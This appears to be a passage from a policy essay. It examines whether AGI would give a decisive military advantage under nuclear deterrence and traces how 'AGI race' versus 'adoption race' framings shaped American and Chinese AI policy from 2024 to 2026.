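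Fearon argued in the RAND volume that neither AGI nor superintelligence would meet the nuclear condition. Until 1945, a country had to defeat an army before it could destroy the cities behind it, but nuclear missiles removed that step. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent of America's population, yet its warheads make it quite secure against invasion. A country that AGI made vastly richer and equipped with better tanks still could not safely march on a nuclear-armed rival's capital. The weaker side could raise the risk of nuclear war until the stronger one decided that the prize was not worth it.

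To escape this, Fearon wrote, a country would need either a first strike that disarms its enemy or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike means finding and destroying submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads at about the same time. Thousands of pieces of hardware and software must work. If a plan has 1,000 independent steps and each works 99.9 percent of the time, the whole plan works only 37 percent of the time. An attacker could improve the odds by sending several weapons after each target. But it could not test the whole plan beforehand, so its leaders would never know how far to trust their estimate of those odds.

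The defender can make its forces harder to target fairly cheaply, by using decoys or moving the forces at random. Fearon mentioned a suggestion that Russia or the United States could keep missile submarines in a large lake, where enemy forces could not hunt them. A cyberattack on the systems that carry launch orders would probably disable them only temporarily, so an attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. States can also isolate those systems from outside networks more strictly than they do now.

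Perfect defence looked even less likely to him. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state facing a flawless missile shield could deliver its bombs some other way. Smugglers bring large quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and a small nuclear device could travel by the same routes. Russia has already sought a way round missile defence with Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, which it began developing for reasons unrelated to AGI.

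Timing is a weak point in this argument. Decoys, new submarines and long-range torpedoes take years to build, so delays slow the defender's countermeasures as well as the attacker's new weapons. Fearon said that the speed of a response would depend on politics and organisation. But the attacker must find nearly all of the defender's warheads, because the defender needs only a few to survive, and a nuclear power with submarines at sea already has that advantage.

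Fearon considered an advantage more plausible in conventional war. If one side could clear its own networks of enemy spyware and disable the other's communications and targeting, he thought, it could gain a great deal, at least in the short run. Better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this kind of superiority "subnuclear dominance" and distinguishes it from a "strategic monopoly", which would upend the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the winner's mercy. The evidence supports the possibility of subnuclear dominance much better than that of a strategic monopoly. Aschenbrenner's conclusion requires a strategic monopoly, but he lists imagined weapons without showing that they would work together, on the first attempt, against an enemy that expects them.

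### What nobody can foresee

Fearon asked how anyone could usefully define something that, by hypothesis, we cannot conceive of. He argued that if a writer may credit AGI with any power that physics allows, including mind control, no policy could protect against it. Rendall and colleagues replied that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were once hard to conceive of, and biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. People who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

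If humans cannot judge what a superintelligence could do, they cannot rule out that AGI would overcome deterrence. Fearon's list of obstacles comes from present-day physics and engineering, and a superintelligence might find a route the list does not cover. But this uncertainty does not make Aschenbrenner's forecast any more likely, because humans also cannot know that a superintelligence would find a submarine fleet.

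Their other reply is that even if a disarming strike is impossible, a government that believes its rival is close to being capable of one may be quick to attack in a crisis. Mueller made the same point in the RAND volume, arguing that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than its actual capabilities. Fearon largely agreed that mutual fear in a crisis was a danger, though he doubted that a leader would calmly plan a first strike. Rendall and colleagues also gave reasons why fear might not lead to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over harmless-looking work in data centres. They thought an attack more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was already in an intelligence explosion.

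### Believers who would not race

Someone can accept every step of this argument and still reject the race. Aschenbrenner, though, wanted the United States and its allies to win by a comfortable margin, partly for safety. He argued that a two-year lead, unlike a two-month one, would let them pause for six months to make sure they controlled their systems. He thought a treaty was unrealistic because either side could break out of it and reach superintelligence first.

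Katzke and Futerman accepted his premise about military advantage but drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that if superintelligence would put China at America's mercy, China has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The United States could avoid that danger only if China had not noticed what was at stake, the project stayed secret, or China expected to win. In the first case, there would be no rival to race. The project would be hard to keep secret because data centres and their power use are hard to hide. If China expected to win, the race would be too close to leave any margin for safety. A machine able to defeat any army would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and it would give the few people in charge of it the means to overthrow their own democracy.

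Katzke and Futerman described the choice as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustrative scores, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country then does better to hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. This result depends heavily on the score for winning alone. If that score were 9, the country would need to think its rival more likely than not to hold back, and if it were more than 10, the country would race whatever its rival did. Aschenbrenner feared Chinese victory far more than American victory, so he would presumably score winning alone high. Katzke and Futerman scored it low because they thought that even the winner would probably face war, loss of control or the end of its democracy. To build trust,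 they proposed letting each side verify that the other was not developing superintelligence.

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors relied on threats instead. They wrote that sole possession of superintelligence might give a nation as overwhelming an advantage as the conquistadors had over the Aztecs. They therefore expected rivals to sabotage any project that came close, first through covert operations and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by striking data centres. They called this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, and thought it could deter everyone from seeking a monopoly. States would still compete over chip supplies and the use of AI in their economies and armed forces, so adoption would remain a determining factor in national strength.

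The scheme works only while sabotage is easy. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) pointed out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, a situation they considered dangerously unstable. A country that hardens its data centres against spies and hackers, as Aschenbrenner urged the United States to do, would therefore leave its rivals with fewer options short of war.

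## Did the AGI framing replace the adoption framing in policy?

Parts of the case for an AGI race had reached the White House before Aschenbrenner published his essay. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the online AI policy publication Transformer, describes how President Biden's senior officials grew more worried about AGI after ChatGPT's release. Many in Washington's policy circles came to think that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance.

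By then the administration already had its main tool, the restrictions it imposed in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, on sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. These controls are weak evidence of belief in an AGI race. They suit one, since the largest AI models need enormous numbers of chips, but the NSCAI commissioners had wanted a two-generation lead in chips in 2021, when they thought AGI was decades away.

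### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He preferred the term "powerful AI" to AGI. He proposed an "entente", an idea he credited to a RAND draft, in which allied democracies would build such AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. Authoritarian countries could then share in the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies. If they refused, according to Transformer, they would face a superior military equipped with AI.

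Amodei's plan uses both framings. Democracies would gain their lead by building the technology first, and much of their influence by spreading it afterwards. The threat has the same weakness Fearon found in Aschenbrenner's argument, because a government with nuclear weapons could refuse the offer and still deter an attack. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark described the strategy as fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, and wrote that some people privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China".

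Amodei continued to argue for tighter export controls. In a follow-up essay in early 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he also wrote about how democracies should limit their own use of AI. His central demand, according to The Decoder, was that they use it only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. His company, Anthropic, had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon.

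### The commission's Manhattan Project

A month after Amodei's first essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, went further. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. All 12 commissioners approved the report. They wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defense secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue.

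They defined AGI as AI "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain, and added in the same sentence that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Matching humans and surpassing the best of them are different goals, and the managers of a crash programme would need to know which one to aim for.

One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). Helberg was then an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to armed forces, and he later became an under secretary of state. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2024), the chapter that accompanies the recommendation, presents evidence about China's chip and AI industries rather than AGI. It cites an estimate that Chinese state-led investment in semiconductors had exceeded $150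 billion since 2014, an official target to increase the country's computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025, and the roughly 50 Chinese companies that were developing AI models.

The military evidence concerned narrow AI. Of almost 2,000 contracts that the PLA awarded between April and November 2020, 119 appeared to be directly related to AI. The largest share of these, 38 percent, was for autonomous vehicles, followed by intelligence and surveillance at 17 percent. As the commissioners acknowledged, the contracts predate ChatGPT, so they could not show what the PLA wanted in 2024.

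The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out on the day of publication that the commissioners brought up AGI only when recommending that the United States build it. He also found that they referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". Lovely compared their claim with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and defence officials wrongly warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

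The missing evidence matters more than the slips about ChatGPT, which do not affect the argument much. The commissioners had, however, received classified briefings and could put material from them in a secret annex. A secret Chinese project might leave few public traces. But the public had only Helberg's word for it, and an earlier claim gave reason for caution. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

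The evidence for the shift towards AGI rests on texts like Aschenbrenner's essay, Amodei's essay and the commission's recommendation, which are the leading examples. These texts show what influential people proposed in 2024, but not how common the argument became among legislators and officials. Measuring that would require a count of hearings and official documents.

### American policy under Trump

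In the defence policy act for fiscal 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, whose work included studying the technologies that could lead to AGI. This put AGI into American defence law as a subject for study, a much smaller commitment than a Manhattan Project.

President Trump's officials disagreed about AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, who led the administration's AI policy at the time, said that winning the race meant "the world runs on the American technology stack", which includes American chips, software and standards. By that test, a country could build the best AI and still lose if too few people used it.

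The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. According to the plan, the benefits will go to whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem", and slow adoption in large, established organisations is a bottleneck. It proposes removing regulations, speeding up data centre construction and getting government departments, above all the Pentagon, to buy AI faster.

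The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* nevertheless treats the plan as part of a strategy for a decisive AGI race, in which the United States must accelerate as much as possible and deny China chips. Data centres and export controls would also serve that strategy. But the plan's stated aims and most of its measures better fit Transformer's reading that the administration sought dominance through wide use of American technology. The two readings overlap because a new data centre can train a more capable model or run existing ones for millions of customers.

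In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order told the Department of Energy to connect federal computers and scientific data, use them to train AI models for science, and build AI agents to test hypotheses and automate parts of research. The mission aimed to speed up discovery in particular sciences, not to build AGI, though believers in an intelligence explosion might see automated research as a step towards one.

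The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 was even closer to what Horowitz had recommended in 2018. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted an "AI-first" force and ordered seven fast-moving projects, including work on drone swarms, AI agents for planning battles and a chatbot service for the department's staff. He also wanted the department to have the newest commercial models available within 30 days of their public release. That deadline implies that companies will build the models and that the Pentagon's task is to use them before its rivals do. The drone budget request of April 2026 followed the same approach.

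### What Beijing says it wants

In August 2025 China's State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, which set a target of more than 70 percent penetration for new kinds of smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. The document doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer notes. Like the 2017 plan, it is mostly about the economy and public services.

Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers. He said they saw AI as a general-purpose technology and that Chinese companies were competing in several other races, to make models cheaper to run, get more people to use them and build AI into cars, robots and other machines. Many of the companies gave their models away for anyone to download and adapt, and by some measures these had become more popular than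 American ones. Chan compared only one Chinese effort to the Manhattan Project, the attempt to make its own semiconductors.

Money explains a large part of China's emphasis on efficiency and adoption. Alibaba, one of China's biggest AI companies, planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each, or about nine times Alibaba's yearly figure. Export controls also limited how many advanced chips Chinese companies could buy. China's emphasis on efficiency and adoption therefore does not prove that its leaders think AGI is far off or unimportant. A government that badly wanted AGI but lacked chips might make many of the same choices, although it would probably concentrate the chips it had.

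*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) makes the best case that China's government is pursuing AGI. Johnson argued that Chinese leaders regard frontier research and wide use of AI as parts of one strategy, so evidence that they promote wide use is not evidence that they neglect frontier research. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed the creation of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In 2023 the city published measures on AGI that covered computing power, training data and ways to evaluate AI systems. Shanghai followed with its own programme in April 2025. That month Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, to seize the advantage in AI and called for advances in basic theory as well as applications.

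Chinese companies are more explicit about pursuing AGI. In September 2025, Wu Yongming, the chief executive of Alibaba, called AGI a certainty and said the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have also said they want to build AGI.

This is good evidence that Chinese companies and cities are pursuing AGI, but weaker evidence that the national government is. Johnson wrote that Xi's 2018 speech on AI "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used", and that the AI Plus policy "effectively designated applied AGI" as a national benchmark. In both cases he inferred the goal from language about breakthroughs, large models and agents, which an official who cared only about adoption might also use. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so a provincial competition in "AGI" applications may be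 about ordinary chatbots.

Chinese researchers who use the term "AGI" also don't all mean the same kind of system. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing institute, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. A government that shared his view would have less reason to gather all its chips for one enormous training run.

China's State Council has not launched a crash project to build AGI. It is building a national network to pool computing power from many data centres, but the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes the network's purpose as making it available across the country for a variety of uses. A crash project would need to reserve computing power for a few researchers.

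China's five-year plan of March 2026 commits the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", according to Transformer. That goes beyond AI Plus and makes it hard to argue that Beijing is indifferent to AGI. But it is a research aim with no deadline, whereas the adoption targets have dates and percentages. The public evidence suggests that China's leaders want AGI, among other things, but have not organised the country to get there first.

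American talk of a race may influence what China does next. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan. One Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

### Horowitz, Scharre and Schmidt since 2021

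Horowitz's views have changed less than the subject he writes about. In 2018 he dismissed the idea of a sudden, decisive AGI in one sentence. By 2025, after he had worked at the Pentagon under Biden, the idea was influential enough for him to attack it as a danger to policy. That September he and Lauren Kahn published "The Cost of the AGI Delusion" in Foreign Affairs, arguing that by chasing superintelligence the United States was falling behind in the race to adopt AI.

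Scharre's worries have also stayed much the same. In 2021 he raised the question of machines that act before people can stop them. He returned to it in a late 2025 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, asking what an AI would have done in place of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. The question arises with narrow AI as well as AGI.

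Schmidt's emphasis has changed more. In 2021 his commission predicted a first-mover advantage, but most of its advice was about adoption. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he co-wrote and published in March 2025, took the possibility of a strategic monopoly seriously but opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI. Five months later he and Selina Xu wrote in the New York Times that Silicon Valley should stop obsessing over superhuman AI, and warned that China was doing more to put existing AI to use. These positions are compatible if AGI might be decisive but nobody knows when it will come. A government would then want to deter a rival's attempt at monopoly and use the AI it has in the meantime.

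One of Schmidt's co-authors on the March paper, Alexandr Wang, then headed Scale AI, an AI company that sells to the Pentagon. Wang had earlier told a congressional subcommittee that the winner would be the country that could "most rapidly and effectively integrate new technology into war-fighting". In January 2025 he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". A contractor can use either framing to ask for more government spending on AI.

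### One race or several?

Some analysts have tried to combine the two framings. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, a summary of their 2025 article in Foreign Affairs, Kahl and Mitre counted five races between the United States and China. Kahl had been the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, and Mitre worked at RAND. They thought the United States was narrowly ahead in the first, the race to AGI, but in a weaker position in the races to bring AI into national security, spread it through the economy and supply AI systems to the rest of the world. The fifth was a race to the bottom on safety, which they said both countries should avoid.

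Kahl and Mitre considered AGI important but doubted that reaching it first would be decisive, because rivals were only months behind and advanced models were becoming easier to obtain. They concluded that victory would depend on who could use AI best. That conclusion is close to Horowitz's 2018 argument, and it would not hold if Aschenbrenner was right about an intelligence explosion.

Listing the races also does not settle what a government should do when two of them conflict. Selling advanced chips to China helps the United States compete for customers, because more of the world then runs on American technology, but it also helps Chinese laboratories catch up in the race to AGI. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has called the export controls "misguided", and David Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. Anthropic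 wanted stricter controls. Which side is right depends largely on how valuable it is to reach AGI first.

In *Superpowers and AGI*, published by CNAS in August 2026, Jacob Stokes set out to explain how the US or Chinese government might gain or lose power as AGI emerged. He divided AGI's arrival into phases, so a country could benefit from being early in one phase and from adopting well in another. He also left open whether China was pursuing AGI at all. Introducing the report, CNAS (2026) observed that people had paid immense attention to whether AGI was possible but had studied its effect on the US-China rivalry less rigorously.

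*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, RAND, 2025) describes a series of exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought that AGI gave a first-mover advantage recommended more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. They held this belief before the exercises began, so the exercises cannot show that it alone produced the advice. Participants also disagreed about what counted as AGI, and therefore about how much time the government had to act.
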